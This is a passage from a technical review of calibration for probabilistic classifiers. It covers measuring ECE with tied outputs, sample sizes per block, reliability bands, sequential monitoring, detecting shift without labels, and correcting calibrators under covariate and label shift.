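Suppose a block has 100 labelled inputs with output 0.80, of which 80 are positive, and the program splits it into two bins of 50. If the file lists the negatives first, the bins have positive rates of 0.60 and 1.00. Each differs from the output by 0.20, so the measured ECE within the block is 0.20, although the block is perfectly calibrated. If the inputs were in random order, the measured ECE would be about 0.03. Negatives can easily come first, for instance when the data are stored by class or when a program sorts pairs of output and label.

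Pernot (2023), in *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression*, studied the same effect on predicted molecular energies. Isotonic regression had recalibrated the expected size of the errors, not class probabilities. The 13,885 predictions had only 138 distinct expected error sizes, and about 1,500 predictions shared one of them. With 50 bins, the calibration error was 0.063 when tied predictions stayed in their original order and 0.33 in the worst case, when they were sorted by the size of their actual errors.

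Random reordering had little effect on the calibration error, which stayed at about 0.064, but it could change the result of a formal test. Two tests rejected perfect calibration in the original order, but one did not reject it in 8% of random orders, and the other did not in 34%. Pernot suggests reporting how much the result varies with the order, or using a version of isotonic regression that produces no ties.

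The simplest remedy for a stepped classifier calibrator is to give each distinct output its own bin. If a bin has too few labels, the team can merge it with a neighbouring bin for the test, but should never split it.

Even a correct measurement of each block misses how the true rate varies within it, because the calibrator gives every input in the block the same output. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022) proves that the expected squared distance between a calibrator's map and the true map equals the remaining calibration error plus the variation hidden by these ties. For the histogram bin with rates from 0.70 to 0.94, the hidden variation is 0.0048.

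### How many labels does a block need?

Suppose a block states a probability of $p_0 = 0.90$ and we want to notice if the true rate is only $p_1 = 0.80$. We accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The normal approximation gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.493+0.337}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 69.$$

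An exact binomial test needs slightly more labels, about 78. For a true rate of 0.85, the formula gives 253. All these labels must come from the block itself.

If only one input in 1,000 falls in the top block, a team that labels inputs at random needs about 69,000 labels to get the 69 it needs from that block. But the team can see the output before labelling the input, so it can select 69 inputs from the top block and label only those. The observed rate is still a fair estimate for the block, as long as the team chooses at random within it. To calculate an ECE from such a sample, the team has to weight each block by its share of all new inputs, not by its share of the labels.

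If a top block outputs exactly 1, it is more useful to test its true rate against the lowest acceptable rate, such as 0.95, than against 1. A single negative refutes a rate of 1 but doesn't show whether the true rate is 0.99 or 0.70.

Testing many blocks also produces false alarms. If 20 well-calibrated blocks are each tested with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one alarm is 64%. Lowering the rate to 0.25% per block keeps the total chance below 5%, but raises the number of labels needed to tell 0.80 from 0.90 in one block from 69 to 139.

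### Reliability diagrams with bands

Continuous outputs have no natural blocks, so a reliability diagram depends on the choice of bins. In the Niamey data, diagrams of one forecasting method with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins looked drastically different. The 2020 paper avoids choosing bins by fitting isotonic regression to the new labels, with the forecasts as scores, and plotting the fitted rates against the forecasts. For the European centre's forecasts, all values from 0.17 to 0.38 received a fitted rate of 0.125, and all from 0.40 to 0.81 received 0.481. Inputs with the same output always get the same fitted rate, so the order of the file has no effect.

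The diagram can have two kinds of band. A consistency band shows how much the curve would vary by chance if the forecasts were calibrated. To compute it, a program repeatedly draws artificial labels from the stated probabilities and refits the curve. A confidence band surrounds the fitted curve and shows which true rates are plausible. A later paper with almost the same title, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), uses consistency bands by default because they show whether chance alone could explain the curve's distance from the diagonal. Both kinds require independent or at least exchangeable cases.

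*Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) constructs a confidence band that holds for all outputs at once with a finite number of labels. It assumes only that labels are independent and that the true rate never falls as the output rises. Because the rate never falls, the rate at the lowest output in a run of neighbouring points can't be higher than the run's average. An exact binomial upper limit for the run therefore also applies to that output and every output below it. Likewise, a lower limit for the run applies to its highest output and every output above it. The band uses the tightest limits from all runs at each output.

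With $N$ distinct outputs there are $N^2+N$ such limits, and the permitted error is split equally among them. Stepped calibrators benefit because they have few distinct outputs. If the total permitted error is 5%, each limit gets 0.25% with four outputs, but only 0.000005% with 1,000. With continuous outputs, the method needs at least 5,000 labels to produce a usefully narrow band.

Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues tested three models that predict low birth weight, using a million US births from 2017. The classical Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares counts in bins, rejected all three, as it tends to do with very large samples. For one of the models, the band contained the diagonal everywhere, and at a predicted probability of 5% it put the true rate between 4.6% and 6.7%. Such limits are evidence that the model is well calibrated, whereas passing an ordinary test only means that the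 test found no error.

A shift can break the assumption that the event rate rises with the prediction. In the Christmas example, covariate shift lowered the rate in the 0.86 block to 0.59, while the 0.70 block stayed correct. If both blocks had the same number of labels, an isotonic reliability diagram would merge them and plot 0.645 for both, which wrongly suggests that the lower block has an error. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) notes that such violations appear as horizontal segments, so a long flat stretch is a reason to look at the separate rates. The upper and lower limits of the 2022 band can also cross, which proves a violation, as happened for the second birth-weight model at predictions between 0.1% and 2.7%.

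### Measuring by refitting

The isotonic diagram measures calibration by fitting a new calibrator to the test labels. Kängsepp and colleagues show that ordinary ECE does the same, because it is equivalent to fitting a line with slope 1 in each bin by least squares and averaging the distance from these lines to the diagonal. The number of bins is therefore a tuning parameter. It can be chosen by cross-validation, which fits the lines on part of the test set and keeps the number of bins whose lines best predict the labels in the rest.

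Any other calibrator can also be used to measure calibration. To compare them as measuring tools, Kängsepp and colleagues used five million synthetic images, enough to estimate the true calibration map almost exactly. They applied each tool to already calibrated outputs, with 1,000 to 10,000 test labels. A continuous piecewise linear curve came closest to the true map, with an average distance of 0.006, compared with 0.009 for 15 equal-mass bins. Isotonic regression was best at ranking six calibrators, but its rankings had a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.66 with the true ones, so small differences between published ECEs may not show which calibrator is better.

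### Slices by group and input type

A block can pass every test even when the calibrator fails on one kind of input inside it. In the loan example, the new branch lowered the repayment rate in the 0.90 block only to 0.885. Detecting this drop by the standards used above would take about 2,580 labels from the block. If the lender looks only at applicants with a missing debt field, 13 repayment outcomes are enough to tell their rate of 0.60 from 0.90.

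The lender has to think of this slice in advance. It can be useful to slice by the record's source, its format, missing fields, customer group or date. Every extra slice adds a test, so the permitted error has to cover the tests on all blocks and slices together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's method searches for badly calibrated regions without a list of groups, but it also needs labelled examples from those regions.

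### Cutoff Calibration Error

Many decisions only require the calibrator to be right about ranges of outputs, such as all those above a threshold. Rossellini and colleagues introduced Cutoff Calibration Error in their 2025 paper for this purpose:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{Cutoff}} = \sup_{I}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f(X))\,\mathbf 1\{f(X)\in I\}\bigr]\bigr|,$$

where $f(X)$ is the output and $I$ can be any interval. For a stepped calibrator, the calculation is easy. Multiply each block's signed error by its share of the inputs, then find the run of neighbouring blocks whose sum is furthest from zero. In the table of four blocks, the products are 0, −0.003, 0.008 and 0.007. The last two give the largest sum, 0.015. The result can never exceed the ECE, since errors of opposite sign within an interval cancel.

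The measure limits how much a better calibrator could improve decisions. Let a false positive incur a loss of $\tau$ and a false negative a loss of $1-\tau$, so that the best threshold is $\tau$. Rossellini and colleagues prove that no non-decreasing remapping of the outputs can lower the average loss by more than $2\Delta_{\mathrm{Cutoff}}$. If the observed rates in the table are exact, this limit is 0.03. At a threshold of 0.85, rejecting the top block would lower the average loss by 0.0035. The limit is loose for any one threshold because it has to hold for all of them.

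Measures that barely change when the outputs change slightly have no such guarantee. In an example adapted from the same paper, three quarters of all inputs are positive, and a classifier outputs 0.749 for every positive and 0.751 for every negative. Changing each output by 0.001 would make them all 0.75 and perfectly calibrated, so a measure based on the distance to the nearest calibrated classifier is almost 0. Yet every decision made with a threshold of 0.75 is wrong, and the Cutoff Calibration Error is about 0.19.

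The paper also proves that the error measured on $n$ independent labels converges to the true error at rate $1/\sqrt n$ for any distribution. The constants are large, so even with 10,000 labels the guaranteed margin at 95% confidence is 0.22. A practical alternative is to draw artificial labels from the stated probabilities, as for a consistency band, and see how large the error becomes by chance.

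For isotonic regression, the paper bounds the true Cutoff Calibration Error by

$$\frac{30+2\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $n$ is now the size of the calibration set. At 90% probability this is 0.035 for a million points and above 1 for 1,000. Platt scaling has no comparable guarantee, as the paper's example with four scores proves, but the authors propose a modified version whose error does go to zero. Unlike these guarantees, a measurement on new labels remains valid after a shift, for the population that supplied the labels.

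Stepped outputs are easier to check than smooth ones because their ECE can be tested for any data distribution, provided each step has enough labelled examples.

### Monitoring over time

A well-calibrated clinical model can gradually become less so as hospitals change their equipment, treatments and admission rules. This is called calibration drift. A hospital that follows up its patients can repeat the block tests as outcomes arrive. But if it tests each month's new outcomes at the 5% significance level, a perfectly calibrated model has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

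*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) avoids this problem with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated, so a large one is evidence against calibration. The user can check it after every outcome and stop at any time. Arnold and colleagues developed their tests for weather forecasts, but the idea is easy to apply to one block.

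For a block with output 0.90 and a suspected rate of 0.80, a sequential test keeps a running product that starts at 1. The product is multiplied by 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 after each positive label and by 0.2/0.1 = 2 after each negative label. If the true rate is 0.90, the expected factor is 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 2 = 1, so the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks it. If the rate is 0.80 from the start, the product reaches 20 after roughly 75 labels on average, about as many as the fixed test needs.

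This simple version is slow to detect a drop after a long good period. After 500 labels at a rate of 0.90, the product is typically so small that detecting a drop to 0.80 takes almost 500 more labels. The hospital can restart the product at regular intervals, but it must then divide the 5% among the restarts.

Late outcomes also require a stricter limit. For forecasts issued $k > 1$ steps ahead, *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) replaces the limit of $1/\alpha$ with $e\ln(k)/\alpha$. For daily forecasts 30 days ahead and $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit rises from 20 to about 185. The paper recommends plotting e-values over time because errors from different periods can cancel in a pooled check. The plot shows which periods to examine, but not what went wrong in them.

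Monitoring can only cover cases whose outcomes become known. A lender, for example, only learns whether the applicants it accepts repay. It can therefore detect that the blocks above the threshold have become overconfident, but not that the blocks below it have become too pessimistic. To test the lower blocks, the lender would have to accept a small random sample of the applicants it normally rejects.

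## What can be detected without new labels?

Unlabelled inputs can reveal changes in the inputs or their scores, but not in the labels. For example, in each of two possible worlds, a model could output 0.25 for half of all inputs and 0.75 for the other half.

| World | True rate at output 0.25 | True rate at output 0.75 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The calibrator is perfect in world A and wrong by 0.5 for every input in world B. The inputs and scores are the same in both worlds, so any check that uses only those must give the same result in both.

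*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives this example and proves that repair without labels has the same limit. If an input's true rate is 0.25 in one world and 0.75 in the other, a procedure that can't distinguish the worlds returns the same number in both. If it returns 0.5, it is off by 0.25 in each world, and any other number is off by more in one of them.

Accuracy is no easier to determine. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) proves that identifying accuracy on unlabelled data is in general as hard as identifying the best possible predictor. Every method for estimating accuracy without labels therefore depends on an assumption about the shift, stated or not.

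Tian, Hsu and colleagues (2021) note in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* that in image data, concept shift, a term they use mainly for images of new classes, usually changes the inputs too. A check on the inputs may then detect a change, but it can't measure how much the labels have changed.

### Counting scores outside the range

The simplest check is to count the new scores that fall below the lowest or above the highest calibration score. If the distribution has not changed and scores never tie, a new score falls outside this range with probability $2/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the size of the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration points, about two of every 1,000 new scores should fall outside the range.

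An alarm at seven or more score outliers has a false-alarm probability of about 3.5%. This figure allows for the fact that the calibration range depends on which extreme scores happened to be in the calibration set. Treating the range as fixed would give only 0.5%. With this limit, the check misses a fault about 6% of the time if the fault gives 1% of inputs extreme scores, and about three quarters of the time if it affects only 0.3%. A team can still withhold the calibrated probability for each score outlier without waiting for an alarm.

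For neural networks, the check works better on logits than on scores, because single-precision arithmetic rounds the score to exactly 1 for every logit above about 17. If the calibration set contained a score of 1, a check on scores would miss all larger logits.

Another useful check is to count the new inputs that fall in blocks with few calibration points. A high count is a reason for caution even without a shift, because the outputs for those blocks were poorly estimated.

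### Counting inputs in each block

The next check compares each block's share of new inputs with its share of the calibration set. If the top block held 5% of the calibration data and now holds 12% of 1,000 new inputs, the excess is

$$\frac{0.12-0.05}{\sqrt{0.05\times0.95/1000}} \approx 10$$

standard errors. This ignores the noise in the 5%. If that figure comes from another 1,000 inputs, the excess is still about 5.6 standard errors.

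With enough data, the test detects changes too small to matter. Among 100,000 new inputs, a rise in a block's share from 5.0% to 5.2% is almost three standard errors. The test can also miss an important change, because scores can move within a wide block without changing its share. In the histogram bin with rates from 0.70 to 0.94, such movement lowered the true rate from 0.82 to 0.79. The check should therefore use narrower bins than the calibrator does.

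Block counts are good at detecting label shift. The hospital calibrator with outputs 0.20 and 0.80 gave each output to half of the study patients. On the ward, where only 10% are sick, 26% of patients get 0.80:

$$0.10\times0.80 + 0.90\times0.20 = 0.26.$$

With 1,000 patients, that is a fall of about 15 standard errors.

The cause is harder to determine. If the hospital assumes pure label shift, it can solve the equation backwards and recover the prevalence of 10%. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* applies the same idea to several classes. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) requires that the classifier's average outputs for the different classes be linearly independent, which holds if it is reasonably accurate on all of them. But if the hospital instead assumes that each output is still correct, the same 26% implies a prevalence of

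$$0.26\times0.80 + 0.74\times0.20 = 0.356.$$

The counts fit both explanations. Under the first, the output of 0.80 should be 0.31, and under the second it is right.

More blocks can sometimes rule out label shift. If only the prevalence has changed, the new counts must be a mixture of the old counts for positives and the old counts for negatives. With these two outputs, any share of 0.80s between 20% and 80% is consistent with label shift, but a share of 10% would rule it out. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) shows that, under certain assumptions, the shift can still be identified when the labels and a few input features change together.

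### Training a classifier to separate old from new

Block counts depend only on the score, so they miss structural changes that do not change the scores. A domain classifier uses the whole input. The team labels the calibration inputs "old" and the recent ones "new", trains a classifier to separate them, and tests it on inputs it has not seen. An AUC close to 0.5 means the classifier could not separate the two sets.

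This check can miss changes that affect few inputs. For example, the lender's program fills in a missing debt as 0. If this happens for every applicant from the new branch, the branch supplies 5% of recent applicants, and 1% of other applicants really have no debt, then the best rule is to classify applicants with a recorded debt of 0 as new. Its AUC is only about 0.525, which could easily arise by chance in a test on 500 old and 500 new applicants. Yet about 30 of the new applicants and five of the old would have a recorded debt of 0, a difference of more than four standard errors. The team should therefore also examine the inputs to which the domain classifier assigns the highest probability of being new.

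A domain classifier also flags harmless changes. A date or sequential customer number separates old data from new perfectly, even if the original classifier never uses it. Removing such fields helps, but the remaining fields may still differ in ways that don't change the outcome rate at any score.

### Comparing two calibrators

Another option is to fit isotonic regression and a smooth calibrator on the same data and compare their outputs. In the ten-point example, the isotonic step function maps a score of 0.65 to 0.50, while temperature scaling maps it to 0.74. These outputs differ by 0.24, so at least one is wrong by 0.12 or more, whatever the true rate at that score.

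That conclusion needs no labels and holds after any shift, but it doesn't show which calibrator is wrong. Agreement is weak evidence that either is right. At a score of 0.99, which is above all ten points, the calibrators output 1 and 0.9995. They nearly agree because both extrapolate towards 1.

Both maps are fixed once fitted, so new inputs can't change how much the maps disagree at a given score. The average disagreement rises only if more inputs fall at scores where the maps already differed. The check is therefore a version of block counting that gives more weight to the uncertain parts of the map.

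The width of a Venn-Abers interval has the same limitation. In the lender's block of 1,000 applicants, the interval is only about 0.001 wide whether or not an applicant's debt is missing, provided the block's boundaries stay the same.

### Measuring distance in feature space

The last check measures how far an input lies from the calibration data in the network's internal features. Some calibrators use the same kind of distance to set a temperature. The check works on single inputs and can detect some structural outliers whose scores are ordinary.

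Tian and colleagues derive two related measures from the logits. If $f$ is the feature vector and $w_k$ the weight vector of class $k$, the logit without an offset is $\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert w_k\rVert\cos\phi_k$, where $\phi_k$ is the angle between the two vectors. With $K$ classes, the gap between the largest logit and the average one is then a product:

$$\max_k z_k - \frac1K\sum_k z_k = \lVert f\rVert\left(\max_k \lVert w_k\rVert\cos\phi_k - \frac1K\sum_k\lVert w_k\rVert\cos\phi_k\right).$$

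Tian and colleagues expect noise and changes of style to shorten the feature vector (the first factor) and new classes to reduce the second factor. An input with factors 10 and 0.5 has the same gap as one with factors 5 and 1, but the length distinguishes them.

Distance-based checks don't detect unusual inputs whose features look ordinary, such as most of the photographs of unseen subtypes and the loan applications that omit a debt.

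False alarms are common when unusual inputs are rare. If the cutoff flags 5% of ordinary inputs and 60% of unusual ones, and 1% of all inputs are unusual, then only about 11% of the flagged inputs are unusual. The cutoff should come from data the network did not train on, because training examples may lie closer together than new ones.

### Do alarms predict a failed calibrator?

Afrin and Shihab tested how well some of these signals predict calibration failures. Eight language models judged the probability that answers to questions were correct, with questions drawn from eight areas, including mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. For each model, the researchers fitted calibrators on one area and tested them on another, giving 448 transfers in total.

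The domain classifier had a median AUC of 1, so it detected a shift in at least half of the transfers. Yet calibration fitted on the old area gave a worse Brier score than no calibration in only 13% of transfers with temperature scaling and 34% with Platt scaling. A classifier that flags so many transfers is little help in finding the ones where calibration does harm. The AUC may also be too high, because the training sets had only about 40 texts and the researchers did not use cross-fitting to keep training and test texts apart.

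The researchers then estimated which signals predicted the Brier score after calibration. The distance between old and new score distributions was not a significant predictor, and its estimated effect had the wrong sign. The unevenness of the weights derived from the domain classifier had no clear effect either. The only reliable predictor was the raw judge's Brier score on 16 labelled answers from the new area, which was more informative than either label-free signal. Each test set had only 24 answers, so the study could have missed a weak relationship.

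### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some methods estimate accuracy directly, without first testing whether the data have changed. The simplest uses the average confidence on the new inputs as its estimate. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues prove in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (2025) that this estimate is unbiased if the confidences are calibrated on the new data. They also derive intervals for the accuracy of a batch. For 500 independent predictions, each with confidence 0.9, the 95% interval is about 0.87 to 0.93.

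The difficulty is the condition that the confidences are calibrated on the new data. If $a_j$ is the calibrated confidence in block $j$ and $\mu_Q(B_j)$ is now the block's true accuracy, then

$$\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy} = \sum_j Q(B_j)\,\bigl(a_j-\mu_Q(B_j)\bigr).$$

The estimate's error is the calibrator's average signed error. If the calibrator is overconfident by 0.10 on every block, the estimate is 0.10 too high. The estimate can't be used to detect this failure because it is computed from the same faulty outputs.

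Kivimäki and colleagues measured this effect with isotonic regression fitted on 25,000 simulated points. They changed the mix of easy and hard inputs but kept each input's label probabilities the same. In one problem, the labels depended on distance from a circle, which logistic regression can't represent with its straight boundary. Its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 51.8%, and its calibration error rose from 0.1% to 27.2%. Its average confidence was still almost 79%, which overestimated accuracy by 26.8 points. For XGBoost, a more flexible classifier based on decision trees, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 87.0%, and the error in estimating accuracy from average confidence stayed near one point. Across all classifiers and shifts, the correlation between calibration error and this estimation error was 0.98 in one problem and 0.99 in the other.

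An accuracy estimate can be correct even when the outputs are wrong, because signed errors can cancel. On the hospital ward, every prediction has confidence 0.80 and 80% of predictions are correct, but both outputs are far too high.

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, which estimates accuracy without treating confidences as accurate probabilities. It chooses a cutoff so that the share of old predictions with confidence above it equals the accuracy on the old data, then uses the share of new predictions above that cutoff as the estimate for the new data. If accuracy was 90% and 90% of old confidences exceeded 0.62, but only 80% of new ones do, the estimate is 80%. In their tests on image and text datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method did much worse in simulations by Kivimäki and colleagues. In a problem with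 a straight boundary, XGBoost's accuracy fell by 3.1 points under the largest shift, but the estimate was off by about six points, so assuming no change would have been more accurate.

### Reweighting before estimating

Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, try to repair the calibrator before using it for an estimate. Their method, PAPE, works in four steps:

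1. Train a domain classifier on old and new inputs.
2. Give each old input the weight $w(x)=\dfrac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}\cdot\dfrac{\hat P(\text{new}\mid x)}{\hat P(\text{old}\mid x)}$, which estimates how much more common such inputs have become.
3. Fit a new calibrator $c$ on the old scores and labels, using these weights.
4. Apply $c$ to the new scores and calculate the expected performance, as if each label were 1 with probability $c(s)$.

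The last step in estimating accuracy is again to average the confidences. In the Christmas example, lottery offers get a weight of 0.25 and newsletters a weight of 4, and the new calibrator returns the correct junk rate of 0.59 instead of 0.86.

The researchers tested PAPE on US census data, with 959 combinations of dataset and classifier. They trained the classifiers on 2015 data, used labelled 2016 data for calibration, and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. The table shows the average error of these estimates, divided by the standard error of performance in such a batch. F1 combines precision with the share of positives found.

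| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| Calibrated confidence without weights | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Weighted outcomes of old predictions | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

PAPE's accuracy estimates were close to the best possible, since random variation between batches alone would produce an error of about 0.8. Most of the improvement over assuming that accuracy hadn't changed came from using calibrated confidence, and the weights added a smaller gain.

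PAPE assumes covariate shift and requires every new kind of input to have some counterpart in the old data. Białek and colleagues add that the weights become harder to estimate as the number of features grows. The loan example violates the covariate shift assumption. A recorded debt of 0 used to mean that the applicant had no debt, but now it often means that nobody asked, so the chance of repayment has changed for the same recorded input. PAPE would give more weight to old applicants without debts, most of whom repaid, and its estimates for the new branch would remain too optimistic.

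*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports how often such estimators detect a change in performance. In tests with linear classifiers and covariate shifts limited to a few features, its own method had a detection power of 0.848, so it missed about 15% of the changes. The methods it was compared with had a power of about 0.14 and missed about 86%. They included versions of the 2022 method for joint shifts in labels and features, which did worst when performance changed a lot.

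Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* that estimators relying only on a model's outputs suffer from that model's biases, which distribution shift amplifies.

Sometimes a team knows the rate of positives without knowing any individual label, for example from a hospital's monthly total of diagnoses. Afrin and Shihab prove that the ECE is at least the difference between this rate and the average output. On the ward, the average output is 0.356 and the true prevalence is 0.10, so the ECE is at least 0.256. The test becomes weak if the team has to estimate both overall rates from labelled samples. With 1,024 labels from the new data, it detected only 13% of calibrators with an ECE above 0.10. Even an exact total would not distinguish the two worlds at the start of this section, because half of all inputs are positive in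 both.

### Five checks applied to four failures

The table applies the five checks to earlier examples. The score outlier is one input with a score of 0.99 in the ten-point example. The structural outliers are the loan applicants from the new branch, who make up 5% of a block with many calibration points. For label shift, the hospital's prevalence falls from 50% to 10%. For concept shift, a new law makes lottery emails less likely to be junk, but the emails stay the same.

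| Check | Score outlier | Missing debt, ordinary score | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score range | Detects it, since 0.99 is above 0.95 | Misses it, since 0.90 is a common score | Misses it, since the range is unchanged | Misses it |
| Block counts | Miss a single input | Miss it unless the branch is large | Detect it, since the share with output 0.80 falls from 50% to 26% | Miss it |
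| Domain classifier | Misses a single input | Can detect the extra zero debts | Detects it if sick and healthy patients have different features | Misses it |
| Calibrator disagreement | Misses it, since the outputs are 1 and 0.9995 | Misses it, since the Venn-Abers width is about 0.001 | Misses it unless more scores fall where the maps differ | Misses it |
| Feature distance | Detects it only if the features are also unusual | Misses it if the record matches a debt-free applicant's | Misses it, since each patient looks familiar | Misses it |

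## Can a calibrator be corrected for the new data?

Users can correct a calibrator if they know something about how the new data differ from the old. What they know determines which correction they can use.

### New inputs without labels

Under covariate shift, importance weighting, which PAPE uses to estimate performance, makes it possible to refit the calibrator without any new labels. Each calibration point gets the weight $w_i = P_{\text{new}}(x_i)/P_{\text{old}}(x_i)$, and the weighted isotonic fit solves

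$$\min_r\ \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,(y_i-r_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad r_1\le r_2\le\dots\le r_n .$$

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm works as before, except that each block's value is the weighted mean of its labels. Suppose the point at 0.60 in the ten-point example has weight 5 and all others have weight 1. The pair at 0.55 and 0.60 then merges to 1/6 instead of 0.5. This is below the value of the pair at 0.35 and 0.45, so all four points merge, and the middle block returns 2/8 = 0.25.

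*Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that the weighted error on old data is an unbiased estimate of the error on new data. With enough data, a weighted fit therefore gives the same calibration map as a fit on new labels. Afrin and Shihab, citing Shimodaira (2000), say this requires that the probability of each label for a given input be unchanged and that every kind of new input also occur in the old data.

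Unequal weights make the fit depend on fewer points. The effective sample size measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the Christmas example, a block of 100 calibration emails, with 80 lottery offers of weight 0.25 and 20 newsletters of weight 4, has an effective sample size of $100^2/325 \approx 31$. In the middle block of the ten points, it is only 2.3 because one point has most of the weight. Users should calculate it for each block, since it can be large for the whole calibration set even when it is small in one block.

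The effective sample size can be high even when old and new inputs don't overlap. If a domain classifier separates them perfectly, it may give every old input a weight of about 0.001. Many programs then rescale the weights to an average of 1, so all the old inputs count equally and the effective sample size is at its maximum. The average weight before rescaling is a better check for overlap. It should be close to 1, and a much lower value suggests that most new inputs have no counterpart in the old data.

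*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* tested weighted calibrators. In its synthetic problem, isotonic regression fitted on old data gave outputs between 0.7 and 0.8 to new inputs that were almost all positive. Weighting the old data by the true density ratios brought the calibration map close to one fitted on new labels.

The paper reports mixed results with estimated weights on 12 transfers between four styles of picture, such as clip art and product photographs. Weighting lowered the ECE of Platt scaling in 11 transfers and left it unchanged in one. Weighting lowered the ECE of temperature scaling in six and raised it in six. In a separate test, adding enough noise to the weights made weighted calibration worse than no calibration.

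The paper estimates the weights from a network's features rather than the raw inputs, which makes extreme weights less likely. But the covariate-shift condition must then hold for the features. If the features leave out something that affects the label, such as whether a debt was recorded, the weights can't correct for it.

### Transferable calibration and retraining

Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, choose a temperature by minimising an importance-weighted ECE. They show that large weights are dangerous because they can magnify errors in the domain classifier's probabilities. If no weight exceeds $M$, the mean squared error of the weights is at most $(M+1)^4$ times that of the probabilities, a factor of 625 for $M=4$ and 10,000 for $M=9$. Their method, TransCal, therefore uses a learned parameter to reduce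 the bias from poor weights and a further correction to reduce random error.

Dong and colleagues avoid weights altogether. Their Expectation Consistency Loss follows from their condition that the average true probability at each score must stay the same. It isn't a post-hoc method, because it changes how the classifier is trained. An extra output layer, trained on the old labels, estimates each input's probability. With two classes, the loss is

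$$L = \sum_j Q(B_j)\,\bigl|\bar\eta_{\text{old}}(B_j)-\bar\eta_{\text{new}}(B_j)\bigr|,$$

where $Q(B_j)$ is the share of new inputs in score bin $B_j$ and $\bar\eta$ is the average estimated probability among the old or new inputs there. Training minimises this loss together with the usual classification loss.

In the Christmas example, the two averages in the block are 0.86 and 0.59. The network can reduce the difference by scoring lottery offers and newsletters differently, so that a change in their mix no longer matters.

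Dong and colleagues tested the method on three collections of digit images, using each in turn as the new data and the other two as the old. The table shows ECE in percentage points for a small network, LeNet-5. The last column gives the ECE when the network is calibrated with labels from the new collection.

| New data | No calibration | Temperature scaling | TransCal | Expectation Consistency Loss | With new labels |
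|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.3 | 27.7 | 26.9 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| USPS | 22.9 | 22.7 | 21.8 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 61.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 21.5 | 1.0 |

The new method did much better than TransCal and changed accuracy by at most about two points across three networks. But its ECE of 21.5 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, is still far too high for most uses. The extra output layer may contribute to this error, since it learns only from the old labels and can be wrong about new inputs.

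### A changed prevalence

Under label shift, the user needs only the new prevalence of each class to apply the odds formula. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) requires every class to occur in the old data, because there is nothing to adjust for a class that doesn't.

The hospital could recover its new prevalence from block counts. The usual alternative is expectation-maximisation (EM), which corrects every output for the current prevalence estimate, takes the average corrected output as the next estimate, and repeats. Starting from 0.50, the hospital's estimates fall to 0.356, 0.269 and 0.217, and continue towards the true value of 0.10.

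Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, report that EM has been the more accurate approach in earlier comparisons. With several classes, however, it needs all the class probabilities to be calibrated on the old data, not just the highest one. Their own method needs less:

1. Count the predicted classes of the most confident inputs.
2. Go through the remaining inputs in order of falling confidence, correct each one for the class shares counted so far, and add its predicted class to the count.
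3. Correct all the inputs with the final shares and count their predicted classes again.

Zhang and colleagues report that the method consistently beat EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The method assumes an accurate classifier that is very confident about most inputs, but the hospital's classifier always has a confidence of 0.80. The method would count the 26% of patients with output 0.80 as sick, and the final correction would not change this, so it would estimate a prevalence of 0.26 instead of 0.10.

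When the prevalences are known or easy to estimate, the correction works very well. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a rise in prevalence from 50% to 80%, with histogram binning as the calibrator. Correcting the bins with estimated prevalences gave almost the same result as using the true ones, and both were close to perfect calibration. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* includes a similar test on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. (The paper calls it covariate shift, but the test varied the class ratio.) When the ratio changed from 1:4 to 4:1, weighting with the known ratio lowered Platt scaling's ECE from 0.163 to 0.040. Fitting on new labels gave 0.037.

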